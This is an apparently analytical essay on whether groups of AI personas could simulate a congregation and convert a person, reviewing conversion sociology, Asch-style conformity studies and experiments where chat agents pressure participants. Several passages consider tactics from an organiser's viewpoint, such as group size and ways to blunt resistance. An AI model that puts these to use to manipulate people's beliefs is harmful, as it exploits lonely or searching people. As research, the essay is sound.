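# Synthetic social proof: AI personas that simulate a community of believers

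## What conversion theory says a community does for a new believer

Social proof is the habit of treating what other people think or do as a guide to what is true or right. People rely on it for small decisions, such as where to eat, and sociologists of religion have found that they also rely on it for large ones, such as which god to serve. In synthetic social proof, the "other people" are AI-generated characters, and one organiser can run as many as the software allows.

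Suppose a woman joins an online group that studies scripture every Tuesday evening, and the eight other members are all AI personas. These are characters that an AI system generates, with their own names, voices and often memories. They remember her name and her mother's operation. They agree on the main points of doctrine but argue over small ones, and each has a story of how belief changed his or her life. She may know they are AI personas, or she may think they are people. In both cases she belongs to a synthetic community, a group around a real person in which most or all of the other members are AI personas. Could such a group convert her, as a human congregation sometimes converts a newcomer?

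Conversion is a lasting change in a person's basic commitments and identity, and it is easy to confuse with compliance or a change of opinion. If the woman says the closing prayer only because the other eight say it, she is complying, which means going along with the group outwardly without changing her private beliefs. Much laboratory work on group pressure measures little more than compliance. If she sincerely changes her mind about one question, such as who wrote a certain epistle, but goes on living exactly as before, she has changed an opinion. If after a year she has left her job to work for the group, broken with her old church and begun to describe her earlier life as a kind of sleep, she has converted. Evidence that a group can get her to say the prayer or change her view of the epistle is not yet evidence that it can convert her.

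### Seven conditions, from one small sect

Much of the research on how people convert starts from one field study, Lofland and Stark's *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965). It describes a tiny group on the American West Coast whose members expected a Korean messiah to preside over the restoration of the Garden of Eden by 1967. Lofland and Stark disguised all the names, but the group was the early American following of Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church. They observed it from the inside from early 1962 to mid-1963, and interviewed converts, relatives, workmates and people who had taken an interest and then left. By mid-1963 they counted 21 converts and had complete information on 15 of them.

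They drew seven conditions from this material and thought that each was necessary and that all seven together were sufficient. They pictured the list as a funnel, with each condition reducing the number of possible recruits. In principle, the funnel began with every American, since the group meant to convert America.

The funnel begins with tension, which a person feels when his life falls short of the one he imagines. Merwin, an early convert, had bought a house to let to students, but the city condemned it and he went bankrupt. His workmate Elmer had failed at college twice and was collecting parts for a small helicopter to herd cattle with. Lofland and Stark admitted that other people have the same kinds of trouble, but they thought the converts had felt theirs more sharply and for longer. Next, the person must see his troubles in religious terms. Someone who attributes them to his psyche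 or to the social order will look for help elsewhere. One former soldier moved back and forth between the group's house and the psychiatric ward of a veterans' hospital, never settling whether his troubles were religious or psychological. The person must also have become a seeker, someone who is dissatisfied with the ordinary churches and is trying alternatives. One convert had been going to Religious Science in the morning and a fundamentalist church in the evening.

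Those conditions all precede contact with the group, and the remaining ones concern the meeting itself. It has to come at a turning point, such as a lost job, a failed exam, a move to a strange town, or a youngest child no longer needing her mother at home. The possible convert must then form an affective bond, or emotional tie, with one or more members, unless one already exists.

Attachment to members is the condition that deserves the closest scrutiny in a synthetic community, because people formed it while they still found the doctrine doubtful or odd. "Final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends," Lofland and Stark wrote. Miss Lee, their name for the missionary who brought the message from Korea, recalled that during her own conversion she had felt alive among the believers while she could not agree with them intellectually. Lester, the most bookish of her American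 recruits, was still trying to resolve problems in the doctrine weeks after he had turned his life over to her. The bonds also followed existing relationships. Miss Lee won over Bertha, a newcomer to the area. Bertha's neighbours Minnie Mae and Alice followed, then Alice's husband Merwin, then Elmer.

The group could also reach strangers. It recruited mainly by attending other people's religious gatherings and posing as fellow seekers. At one such retreat, a young housewife felt an overwhelming love for Lester when she first saw him, before he had told her anything.

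A convert's attachments outside the group must also be missing or neutralised. One newly married student was torn between the group and his wife, who could not accept it. He burst in before a prayer meeting and announced in tears that he was finished with the group, though he still thought its message was probably true. It took him months to stop believing it.

A person who met these six conditions would profess the faith. Lofland and Stark called such people "verbal converts" and those who showed their commitment in deeds "total converts". Verbal converts became total converts through intensive interaction, meaning daily and even hourly access to people already committed, under the same roof if possible. Miss Lee's first five recruits remained verbal converts for many months. They gave their time and money only after she moved into Merwin and Alice's home, a few dozen yards from Bertha and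 Minnie Mae. Living so close together, they came to interpret each day's small events through the doctrine, and when one of them wavered, those who were firm at that moment helped her through. Another woman gave up her private apartment only after eleven months of persuasion. Two months after moving in with the group, she had gone from lukewarm to wholly dedicated, and she later returned to Germany as a missionary.

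### What survived the tests

Lofland and Stark warned that their model, drawn from one small sect, might not apply to other groups. Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, tested it on Nichiren Shoshu of America, a Buddhist movement whose members chant to a sacred scroll and recruit others to do the same. Snow had spent a year and a half in the movement as a nominal convert, and the two also drew a random sample of 504 testimonies from its newspaper. Members who volunteer a testimony for print tend to be keen, so the sample suits a study of committed converts but not one of less committed members.

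The evidence did not support most of the funnel. Members reported about three personal problems each, which at first seemed to confirm the role of tension, but surveys of ordinary Americans found much the same complaints. Several members also said they had realized how wretched they were only after they took up chanting, and one had thought himself "pretty cool" at the time. Snow and Phillips concluded that converts reinterpret their pasts in light of the new faith, so the misery may be a product of the conversion as easily as its cause. Turning points had the same weakness. Members mentioned divorces and lost jobs, but what they called the turning point usually came later, inside the movement. For one woman it was a convention where the movement's president waved in her direction. Of the 330 testimonies with enough detail to classify, only 22 per cent showed a religious outlook or any religious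 searching beforehand. As for outside ties, 82 per cent of these members had joined through friends or relatives, and joining often improved family relations.

Snow's evidence supported the roles of affective bonds and intensive interaction. Of the fifteen most active members in his own cell, thirteen had joined through a spouse, a relative or a friend. The movement also gave each newcomer a Junior Group Leader, usually the person who had recruited him. The leader kept in constant touch, answered questions, came to the house to correct his chanting and took him out recruiting. In effect, the leader showed him how a member thinks, talks and acts. Members warned one another that a newcomer who lost this link would probably drift away.

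Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, then compared ten case studies, among them Hare Krishna, the Mormons, a UFO group and the Unification Church itself. They set aside tension, the religious outlook and the turning point, largely for the reasons Snow and Phillips had given. Seekership and the loss of outside attachments each appeared in six of the ten groups, mostly in those that the public regarded as deviant and that asked members to give up their previous way of life. Neither was necessary in respectable groups. Only affective bonds and intensive interaction seemed necessary in every group, and Greil and Rudy described conversion as coming to see that reality is what one's friends say it is. They saw nothing specifically religious in this, and thought that any organisation that sets out to change people's identities would be structured in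 a similar way.

"Indispensable" is a little strong for the evidence. Bonds mattered in eight of the ten groups, but the UFO group discouraged close ties between members, and the study of Mormons found no important role for them. Greil and Rudy answer that neither was a clear case of conversion. That is fair, but setting aside the exceptions makes the rule easier to defend. They count intensive interaction in all ten groups, yet their own table lists "no evidence" for the Mormons, and for the UFO group they had to accept total involvement in the group's aims as a substitute for contact with other members. They also concede that many studies of this type never checked whether anybody's beliefs had changed. Active members of the UFO group continued to doubt what its leaders taught, so some of the "converts" in this literature may have been complying without believing.

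The social half of the model survives these qualifications, and it bears on the Tuesday group. Software can very easily supply hourly access to committed believers, which Miss Lee could provide only by moving house, although Lofland and Stark had physical nearness in mind and a chat window offers none. Affection is harder to supply, because most recruits to Nichiren Shoshu followed somebody they already knew, and AI personas have no existing friendships to draw on. They are in the same position as the members who stopped strangers in the street. That approach accounted for 18 per cent of recruits and, Snow observed, worked only if a bond formed afterwards.

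### How much the convert brings along

Other researchers would say this account still makes the convert too passive. James Richardson, in the *Conversion* entry of the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, contrasts an older view, in which deprivation or psychological technique acts on a helpless recruit, with one in which recruits weigh alternatives, negotiate the terms of membership and decide. Lofland came to hold a similar view, and by 1978 he was urging researchers to look at "how people go about converting themselves".

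Lewis Rambo's model, from the 1990s, accommodates both views. It has seven stages: a context that favours change, a crisis, a quest for something better, an encounter with an advocate of the new faith, a period of interaction, a commitment and the consequences. The order can vary, and people can go through the stages several times. Rambo holds that during the interaction a group influences the newcomer through relationships, rituals, roles and rhetoric. Relationships are the bonds already described. Rituals get her to do what believers do, roles give her a job that only a believer would have, and rhetoric teaches her to explain her own life in the group's shared vocabulary.

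An eighteen-month field study based on Rambo's stages offers the best reason to doubt that the group matters as much as the sociologists think. A researcher sat every week with the five other members of a newly formed circle of spiritualists, who believe that the dead speak through mediums. The researcher concluded that most of the conversion process had taken place before any of them had formal contact with an advocate of the movement. They arrived disaffected, convinced that there had to be something more to life, and already searching. The two who became full converts were those whose beliefs had been closest to spiritualism when they joined. Others took the parts that suited them or drifted away. On this account, the group mainly confirms what a person was ready to believe, so eight AI personas would add very little.

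The objection deserves weight, but it claims too much. Everyone in the circle had answered a newspaper advertisement or followed a friend's recommendation, so people who were not searching could not appear in the study. The researchers learned about members' earlier lives from the members themselves, while they were taking part, and Snow and Phillips had found that such recollections shift with the new faith. The histories also count against the objection. As the researchers read them, members had been discontented and searching many times before, but nothing came of it because they had no one to meet.

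The group first had new members take part in its rituals. They sat in a candlelit ring, held hands, recited an invitation to the spirits and tried to speak for the dead, in several cases well before they believed that anyone could. One confessed to the researcher that no spirit had been involved when she "channelled", and asked whether any of it was real. She was complying without believing. As the rituals continued, people in that position either came to believe or left. Those who stayed took on public tasks, such as defending spiritualism to sceptics. They also heard the leader's stories about her own life, including one in which her spirit guide had talked her out of a car journey that ended in a crash.

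Predisposition and the group seem to explain different parts of conversion. Snow and Phillips granted that most converts were interested to begin with, but replied that interest does not explain how a faith becomes the centre of a person's life, or why someone with a dozen faiths on offer settles on a particular one. The group's influence would explain both. A synthetic community should therefore have its best chance with someone who is already looking, and who might well find it on her own.

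### How few people a real community converts

The Unification Church of the 1970s is a good case for judging how well a human group does this when it tries hard, because its enemies thought its methods were irresistible. Parents paid large sums to have their grown children kidnapped and "deprogrammed", believing the movement had left the children no will of their own.

The sociologist Eileen Barker obtained a list of the movement's British members, interviewed a random sample of them for at least eight hours each, and lived in its centres for days or weeks at a time. BRIN, a catalogue of data on British religion, lists questionnaires from 224 members and 217 people who had attended workshops. *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (Barker, 2011) recounts that she also followed more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area during 1979. Ninety per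 cent did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. The Spectator (1984), reviewing her book, reported that ten per cent of workshop volunteers joined for more than a week and four per cent were full-time members two years later.

These workshops came close to the conditions that the theory prescribes. Members never left a guest alone and lavished attention on everyone; Barker was told in Liverpool that she had a beautiful nose. Galanter (1980), in *Psychological induction into the large-group*, found nearly the same yield in an American study that tested people before and during a 21-day sequence of workshops. After the first two days 71 per cent dropped out, and 9 per cent joined in the end. Those who stayed past the opening weekend felt more warmly towards the group than those who left, as Lofland and Stark would predict. Among those who stayed, however,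 the eventual joiners felt no warmer towards the group and believed no more strongly than those who dropped out late, but they had weaker personal ties outside it.

About ten of every hundred people who volunteered for a weekend with a devoted and practised community joined, and about four remained after two years. Volunteers were already a small, self-selected group, so the proportion of the general public who joined must have been far smaller. Barker (2018), in *The Unification Church*, estimates that in the late 1970s and the 1980s the movement probably never had more than a few thousand members in the West, and a few hundred at most in Britain.

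A synthetic community that converted one in twenty-five willing participants would be doing as well as the Unification Church, whose recruitment was famously intensive. Any claim of a much higher rate would need explaining. The Church's members had to feed, house and flatter each guest themselves, which limited how many people it could try to convert. An organiser using AI personas has no such limit, so even a rate of a few per cent could produce many converts, provided that personas can convert people at all.

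A new believer finds consensus, belonging and role models in other members. Insulation and commitment keep her in the community.

| What a congregation provides | What the conversion studies observed | What a substitute would have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Members agree on the doctrine, explain daily events by it and steady anyone who wavers | Several voices that she counts as separate judgements, and that still agree when she raises doubts |
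| Belonging | An affective bond forms before belief, usually along an existing friendship | Attachment strong enough for her to care what the personas think of her, with no earlier friendship to build on |
| Role models | Experienced members show how a believer thinks, talks and lives, and give up time and wages for the cause | Lives she can imitate, with some credible sign that the belief costs the believer something |
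| Insulation and commitment | Newcomers have daily contact with committed members, take on public tasks and, in stigmatised groups, loosen their outside ties | Near-constant presence, real tasks for her to do, and a hold that survives her family's questions and the discovery of what the members are |

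## How agreement among people changes one person's judgement

Agreement is the easiest of a congregation's influences to study in a laboratory, because a researcher can leave out the friendship, ritual and role models and keep only several people who give the same answer. The psychologist Solomon Asch did this in the early 1950s, using questions that people could easily answer on their own.

### Asch's lines

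Asch gathered small groups of male students for what he said was a test of visual judgement. He showed them a line with three others beside it, and each student said aloud which of the three was as long as the first. One student in each group was the real subject. The others, usually six to nine of them, were confederates, people who pose as ordinary participants while following a researcher's or organiser's script. The subject sat near the end of the row and heard nearly everyone else answer before his turn. In the main version, the group judged 18 sets of lines. The confederates answered correctly on six and all gave the same wrong answer on the other twelve, the critical trials.

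In Asch's experiments, people who judged the lines alone made almost no mistakes. According to Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, his 123 subjects gave the group's wrong answer on 36.8 per cent of the critical trials. This is a share of answers, not of people. In a Bosnian replication listed in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, 59 per cent of the students went along with the group at least once.

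Asch also varied the number of confederates. One or two had little effect, three had much more, and larger groups had no more effect than three. He thought that three people were enough to represent what anybody would see, and that additional people only confirmed it.

Latané and Wolf (1981) recount in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities* that errors fell from 33 to 13 per cent when Asch gave the subject one partner who answered correctly. The partner might have helped by supporting the subject's view, or simply by breaking the group's consensus. To find out which, Asch tried a dissenter whose answer was even further from the truth than the majority's. Conformity still fell sharply, even though this dissenter didn't support the subject's view. Asch concluded that conformity fell mainly because the consensus was broken, but later studies only partly supported him.

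If he was right, the eight personas in the Tuesday study group can quarrel about small matters, which makes them seem like people, and still keep most of this pressure on the woman. They would lose it if one of them disagreed with the others on the point she doubts. Someone outside the group, such as a sister on the telephone who thinks the doctrine is nonsense, might also break the pressure, as the partner did for Asch's subjects.

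Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, combined 133 experiments modelled on Asch's, with 4,627 participants from 17 countries. On average, subjects erred on 29 per cent of critical trials. In the closest copies of Asch's procedure they erred on 25 per cent, well below his own figure. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. Conformity was higher in countries where people put the group before the individual. American subjects conformed more when the right answer was harder to see and less when the majority belonged to a different group. Friends were hardly more persuasive than strangers, although one Japanese study found them much more so. Bond and Smith suspect that students saw unknown fellow students as members of their own group. A newcomer may therefore be influenced more by whether the others resemble her than by whether she knows them.

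Franzen and Mader ran the experiment again in 2021 with 210 students at the University of Bern. Each subject sat with five confederates and judged ten sets of lines, six of them critical. Subjects with no reward for accuracy erred on 33 per cent of the critical trials. Paying others, chosen at random, one Swiss franc for every right answer weakened the group's influence but did not remove it, and they erred on 25 per cent.

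The Bern students then answered five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics, on which nobody could be plainly wrong. When asked whether trade unions should have more power, 72 per cent of subjects said yes if the confederates had said yes, compared with 29 per cent if the confederates had said no. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points, so roughly that share of the students would have given whichever answer the others had just given. The questions were mild, however, and Franzen and Mader point out that the students may rarely have thought about them. They add that people might resist the group more on opinions tied to their identity. Religious beliefs are often tied to identity.

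Richard Crutchfield had found a similar effect in the 1950s with a harsher statement. Under group pressure, 58 per cent of 50 people agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 19 per cent of 40 people who answered alone.

### Two reasons to agree

In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons people go along with a group. Under informational influence, people agree because they take the group's view as evidence about reality, while under normative influence they agree to be accepted or to avoid exclusion. Suppose a woman accepts her group's dating of an epistle. The influence is informational if she accepts it because she thinks eight careful readers are unlikely to be wrong, and normative if she does so because she doesn't want to spoil the evening.

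The difference matters for conversion, because a person who agrees only to be liked has no reason to keep agreeing away from the group. A textbook chapter, OpenTextBC's *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming*, attributes "real, long-lasting changes in beliefs" to informational influence. The changes may be real, but an experiment like Asch's can't show that they last, because a session is over within the hour.

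One way to tell the two apart is to let subjects answer in private. A subject who fears only ridicule should then give the right answer. Bond and Smith expected less conformity under these conditions but found no significant difference. *Group Size and Conformity* (Bond, 2005), which covered 125 experiments, also found that the effect was broadly as large in private as in public. Fear of standing out therefore cannot be the whole explanation, even when subjects are judging lines that anyone can see.

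The comparison between public and private answers is rough. Only 15 of Bond's 125 experiments used private answers. As *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* points out, the usual method compares people who answer aloud with different people who answer privately. This method also singles out the private subject, who has to wonder why everyone else is answering aloud.

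A study by Robert Baron and colleagues (1996) suggests when informational influence should be strongest. Ninety people had to identify a man they had briefly seen, each alongside two confederates who agreed on the wrong man. Some of the subjects could win 20 dollars for accuracy. The money cut conformity by about half, to 15 per cent, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. People who badly wanted to be right relied more on the others when they could not see the answer for themselves. Franzen and Mader warn that the sample was small. Still, doctrine resembles the hard version of the task, because a seeker cares a great deal about the answer and has no direct way to check it.

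### What each extra voice adds

Software can supply eight believers or eight hundred, so it is worth knowing what the additional ones would contribute. The psychologist Bibb Latané proposed a general law of social impact. The effect of other people on an individual depends on their strength (status or ability, for instance), their immediacy (how near they are in space or time) and their number, and the three multiply one another. With strength and immediacy held constant, the law becomes

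I = s × N^t

where I is the impact, N is the number of people exerting influence, s is the impact of one person in that situation, and t is an exponent below 1. Because t is below 1, each further person adds less than the one before.

Latané and Wolf fitted a power law to a study in which high-school students judged lines while groups of up to seven people disagreed with them. The best fit was I = 14 × N^0.46, where I is the percentage of trials on which the student conformed and N is the number of opponents. One opponent gives 14 per cent, two give about 19, four give about 26 and eight would give about 36. The first voice adds 14 percentage points, the second about five and the eighth about two. An organiser would need about four and a half times as many voices to double the effect.

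Latané's own team found the same pattern outdoors when they asked 1,008 students on a campus to sign "yes" or "no" to questions about local newspapers, on sheets that already carried strangers' signatures. When there was one signature, 20 per cent of those who would otherwise have disagreed with it signed the same way. Conformity rose with every increase up to twelve signatures, though more and more slowly. *Group Size Effects on Conformity* (Stang, 1976) reports a similar experiment with petitions, in which students were more likely to sign after four earlier signatures than after none, but eight or twelve made no further difference.

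The exact shape of the curve remains unsettled. The fitted equation has no upper limit, so at 72 opponents it predicts conformity on more than 100 per cent of trials. Bond found only 16 studies that had varied the size of a unanimous group, and few of them used large groups. He also found that Asch's reports give different numbers of confederates, and that in the high-school study boys had filled the even-numbered groups and girls the odd-numbered ones. In Bond's own analysis, adding people to the majority had only a weak effect on public answers.

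Bond's most surprising result concerns people who sat face to face with the majority but answered privately. In the four experiments of this kind, conformity fell as the majority grew, and the effect with the largest group was less than half the effect with the smallest. Bond suggests that subjects may have become suspicious when so many people agreed on something so odd, or that they may have shown reactance, which is resistance to persuasion that feels like a threat to one's freedom of choice. Four experiments are too few to establish either explanation, but they give an organiser some reason to hesitate before adding more believers to a group.

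Latané also argued that when several people are the target of the same influence, they divide it, so each feels less of it than they would alone. The woman faces the eight by herself. At a real church's introductory evening there would probably be other newcomers, and one of them might raise an eyebrow and give her the ally that Asch's subjects lacked.

### Whether a majority changes minds

The French social psychologist Serge Moscovici doubted that majorities convince anybody. He argued that people publicly agree with a majority to avoid looking deviant, but keep their own opinion. A minority can't apply the same pressure, but if its members consistently repeat their view and refuse to compromise, others infer that they are confident and committed, and begin to reconsider the matter in private. Moscovici called this private change "conversion", though he meant something much smaller than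 a change of faith.

In the standard demonstration of minority influence, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (1977) showed blue slides to groups of six ordinary participants and one to four confederates, who insisted that the slides were blue-green. The participants said "blue-green" more often than people in groups without confederates, and three confederates were more effective than one or two. A minority can evidently influence a majority, but everyone in this study answered aloud, as in Asch's, so the results don't show that the participants' private judgement changed.

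If Moscovici is right, unanimity is the wrong way to convert a woman, because it would lead her to say the closing prayer without believing it. The evidence supports him only in part. Bond and Smith thought his account of majorities was well supported in experiments like Asch's, where the correct answer is obvious. But they also found no less conformity in private answers than in public ones, which is hard to reconcile with his account. Latané and Wolf cited two experiments from 1980 that failed to confirm his claim that majorities and minorities influence people in different ways. They argued that both work by the same process, to different degrees.

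A later set of experiments, *Group consensus in social influence*, partly supported both Latané and Moscovici. A source that the researchers described as large had more influence than one they described as small, whether it was a majority or a minority, which supports Latané. However, large sources changed attitudes through a mental shortcut, and only a small minority led people to examine the message carefully, which is close to Moscovici's view.

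Some evidence also suggests that the effect of a majority can last. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (Mallinson and Hatemi, 2018) cites a study in which people's political attitudes stayed changed after they had met a group that unanimously opposed them. In the paper's own experiment, 38 per cent of participants changed their opinion on a local political issue after a face-to-face discussion of 30 to 45 minutes, compared with 8 per cent of those who received only written information opposing their view. The experiment had only 58 participants, so the percentages are rough. Unlike Asch's confederates, the discussion groups offered arguments as well as agreement, as a congregation does.

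Moscovici's claim that majorities produce only compliance therefore looks wrong. But he was right that people often agree outwardly without changing their minds. This fits the members Lofland and Stark called verbal converts, who professed the faith for months before they gave anything up for it.

Believers are a unanimous majority within a sect but a tiny minority outside it. Their willingness to look foolish to outsiders may persuade a newcomer more than their number does. Human believers risk ridicule and lost friendships, but it is much less clear what an AI persona risks.

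Recruits also sometimes change the groups they join, and *A Social Psychological Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims* favours research on minority influence because it allows for this.

### Crowds and planted majorities

Mass evangelism looks like a natural test of how agreement affects judgement. Billy Graham and other American preachers ended their "crusade" meetings with an altar call, inviting anyone who was moved to walk to the front. Everyone in the stadium could see how many others were going. Latané counted "inquiring for Christ" among the applications of his theory, which allows two opposite predictions. A larger crowd should produce a larger proportion of inquirers if the people walking forward influence those still seated, but a smaller proportion if the preacher's influence is divided among the audience.

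Newton and Mann (1980) examined crowd size and the share of people who came forward at crusades. A correlation in either direction would leave the cause open, because nobody assigns people at random to large and small crowds. Johnson, Choate and Bunis (1984), in *Attendance at a Billy Graham Crusade*, treated attendance as a matter of how organisers mobilise people and resources. In Christianity Today's *"Church Growth" Leader Win Arn Responds to Firebaugh's Conclusions*, Arn and his opponent agreed that crusades succeed better when local churches play a central part. This complicates any comparison by crowd size, because a church that fills ten coaches makes the crowd bigger and may also bring people who have already decided to go forward.

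People who go forward at an evangelistic crusade are seldom converting. Arn said that over half of those who responded at the crusade he studied described themselves as Christians rededicating their lives, and that perhaps a few of them could count as new converts.

According to a well-known account credited to Altheide and Johnson (1977), trained counsellors walked forward on cue at altar calls, so that people still in their seats saw a crowd already moving. The church newsletter Words Fitly Spoken, summarising research on one Graham crusade, gives a milder picture. Preparations began 18 months ahead and included training local church members as counsellors, and many people got in line early. The counsellors had an honest reason to be at the front, since their job was to talk to whoever came, but anyone who mistook them for inquirers would have overestimated the response. Even if the stronger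 account is right in every detail, it doesn't show how many people would have come forward without this staging.

The laboratory evidence on planted majorities is much better, because nearly all the experiments used them. The members of Asch's majority gave answers they did not believe. In 39 of the experiments that Bond and Smith collected, there was no actual majority. The researchers used a method of Crutchfield's, in which each subject sat in a booth and saw false signals of how the others had answered. Bond found effects broadly as large with this method as with live confederates. Latané's majority existed only in print, on newspaper sheets.

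Instead of using actors, Kazuo Mori and Miho Arai (2010) gave participants polarised glasses that made one person see different lines from the rest. The 16 women in the minority position conformed about as much as Asch's subjects had, while the ten men did not. The samples were tiny, but the results give no sign that a sincere majority is more persuasive than a scripted one.

A majority can therefore sway someone even if its members are insincere, physically absent or nonexistent, as long as that person believes it is real. Franzen and Mader excluded three students who recognised Asch's experiment or suspected that others in the room were confederates. This was sensible for their purpose, and three people could not have altered the result. But their figures therefore describe people who had not seen through the group, and cannot be used to predict how someone would respond to a majority she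 knows is artificial.

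## Experiments in which people face a group of AI agents

The woman in the Tuesday group may know that her eight companions are software, whereas Asch's subjects believed the people beside them were fellow students. The experiments relevant to her case are those in which researchers tell people that the others are artificial, or at least let them suspect it. The earliest of these used robots.

### Robots in place of confederates

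In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) had people match vertical lines on a screen, much as Asch had. According to Gizmodo, 60 adults took part. Some judged the lines alone, some with three human peers and some with three of SoftBank's humanoid Nao robots. The human peers swayed the adults, as Asch's confederates had, but the robots did not. When Vollmer and colleagues repeated the study with children aged seven to nine, the children conformed to the robots.

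Jürgen Brandstetter and colleagues had already tested adults with a robot majority in 2014, and the adults did not conform either. But in a 2018 experiment by Nicole Salomons and colleagues, adults played a game with several robots in which the questions had no obvious answer, and they sometimes changed their answers to match the robots'. Based on their reading of the robot research, Lee and Lee (2026) write in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* that people tend to conform when they trust the robots, and that they need to see at least three robots before they regard them as a group.

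Like robots, human majorities have more influence when the answer is hard to see, but they can also sway an adult's judgment of a line in plain view, which robots apparently cannot do. Perhaps adults will use a robot's answer when they need information, but don't much mind looking foolish in front of it. Robots would then have some informational influence and very little normative influence, though an experiment with chat agents found nearly the opposite.

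### One, three or five agents

An organiser has reason to use a group of AI agents only if the group achieves more than a single agent would, and a single agent can already be very persuasive. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

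Song, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, tried to isolate the effect of the number of agents. They recruited adults online, told them they would be talking to AI agents, and randomly assigned them to one, three or five agents. The agents had cartoon faces and names such as Bella and Cody, and an additional "host" agent ran the conversation. Each participant discussed whether self-driving cars should be allowed on public roads and whether violent video games contribute to youth violence. The agents supported the participant's view on one topic and opposed it on the other.

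The researchers wrote the arguments in advance, and every participant heard the same ones. A single agent made all of them, while groups of three or five agents took turns. The language model GPT-4 wrote only short replies that acknowledged what the participant had said or asked for more. If three agents changed people's opinions more than one did, better arguments could not be the reason.

Participants answered five questions on each topic before and after the conversations, on a scale from 1 to 6 with no neutral option. When the agents disagreed with them, participants who faced three agents moved an average of 0.51 points towards the agents' position, while those who faced one agent moved 0.16 points away from it, although both groups had read the same arguments. Five agents were not reliably more persuasive than one. Three agents were more persuasive than one on video games, but the number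 of agents made no difference on self-driving cars.

When the agents agreed with the participant, Song and colleagues found a larger shift towards the extreme with five agents (0.58 points) than with three (0.13). The shift with a single agent (0.25) did not differ reliably from either, so this is weak evidence that a group entrenches an opinion more than one agent does. The result is also puzzling because, for anyone who stays on the same side of the scale's midpoint, becoming more extreme is the same as moving towards an agreeing agent, yet the groups did not differ in how far they moved towards the agents. The finding needs replication before anyone builds on it.

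The questionnaire about social pressure gave a clearer result. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, statements such as "I felt like I had to agree with the agent(s)' opinion". When the agents opposed them, the average score for normative influence was 2.9 with one agent and about 3.8 with three or five. These scores are below the middle of the scale, so the pressure was mild. Participants knew they were talking to software, but some still reported feeling pressure in their written answers: one who had faced a single agent, four who had faced three and six who had faced five. One of them said it felt like being shut out of a high-school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI".

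Informational influence did not rise with the number of agents, and participants did not find the arguments more convincing when more agents delivered them. Song and colleagues suggest that people see AI agents as outputs of one system, so a second agent who agrees only repeats the first. They may be right, but they did not ask participants about this. They measured informational influence with two statements about whether the agents had influenced or persuaded the participant. Someone could agree with these because the argument was good or because of the number of agents who made it.

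It is also unclear how normative pressure could have changed participants' opinions, since they recorded their final opinions in a survey after the chat had ended, when they no longer had a group to please. The discomfort may have made some of them reconsider, and others may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

Two features of the experiment make its results less certain. Two participants who felt left out mentioned a remark that the agents all agreed with one another, and one of them attributed it to the host. That remark only makes sense about a group of agents, so the host's wording may have created some of the pressure. The people who met five agents were also about seven years younger on average than the others, and within that group younger participants reported more pressure. Age may therefore explain part of the apparent effect of the number of agents.

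The groups were small, with about 30 people in each. The paper gives the total number of participants as both 93 and 94, though the exclusions and the education figures both add up to 94. The researchers made eight comparisons, testing for changes of opinion and changes in extremity on each topic, with agreeing and disagreeing agents. Three were statistically significant. The two that concern movement towards the agents have p-values of roughly 0.02 and 0.03, calculated from the published statistics. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the number of agents had no effect. A strict correction for eight tests would require a p-value below about 0.006. That correction is harsher than necessary because the comparisons overlap, but the advantage of three agents over one is still only a promising result from one small study.

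### Reactance, or why five might persuade less than three

Five agents did not clearly move opinion, which is odd if they create at least as much pressure as three. Song and colleagues attribute this to reactance. When five agents in a row tell a participant that she is wrong, she may feel that they are denying her the freedom to hold her own view, and she can reassert it by refusing to move or by moving further from their position. Each additional voice would then add both to the apparent consensus and to the feeling of being pushed, and beyond some number the second effect would outweigh the first. Agents who agree with her don't threaten that freedom, so a larger group of them could go on strengthening her opinion.

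Reactance fits the results, but the researchers proposed it after seeing them and acknowledge that they did not measure it. The data also do not establish that five agents persuaded less than three. Three agents differed reliably from one and five did not, but this does not show a reliable difference between five and three. Participants' self-reports suggest the opposite, as the share who said that opposing agents had changed their opinion at least somewhat rose from 18 per cent with one agent to 29 per cent with three and 37 per cent with five.

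Bond's review includes four experiments in which larger human majorities won less private agreement, which gives the idea a little independent support. But these experiments don't show where the turning point would be for a group of personas.

An organiser could also try to prevent reactance. Song and colleagues suggest telling people at the start that they need not agree, or thanking them afterwards for considering another view. In the Tuesday group, one persona might tell the woman to take all the time she wants and make up her own mind. Song and colleagues also suggest letting a few agents take the user's side, which is riskier for the organiser. She would feel less ganged up on, but she would also have an ally, and having an ally made Asch's subjects much less likely to conform.

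### A unanimous group against a lone dissenter

Lee and Lee tested how much such allies matter. They put each of 127 British and American adults into a chat with three AI agents, all running on GPT-4o. Each participant first rated their opinion from −50 (strongly oppose) to +50 (strongly support) and their confidence. The agents then commented in four rounds, and the participant answered again after each one.

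In the majority condition, all three agents opposed the participant's first answer throughout. In the minority condition, one agent opposed it and two supported it. The diffusion condition started the same way, but one supporter changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

Each participant discussed one question of value, such as whether customers must always leave a tip, and one factual claim, such as whether koalas belong to the bear family. Because the three agents argued against each participant's initial view, they defended the correct answer to some people and a wrong one to others. The experiment therefore shows how much people changed their views, but not whether such a group makes them more accurate.

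Lee and Lee's main finding concerns absolute change, the distance between a participant's first answer and a later one, regardless of direction. This is easy to mistake for persuasion, but it also counts movement away from the agents. For example, two people might both start at +20 and meet three agents who oppose them. If one falls to −10 and the other takes offence and rises to +50, their average absolute change is 30 points, but their average net movement towards the agents is zero.

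The table gives both measures, averaged over the four later measurements. The figures are calculated from the coefficients of Lee and Lee's statistical models and rounded to whole points on their 100-point scale. A negative number in the last column means participants became firmer in their original view.

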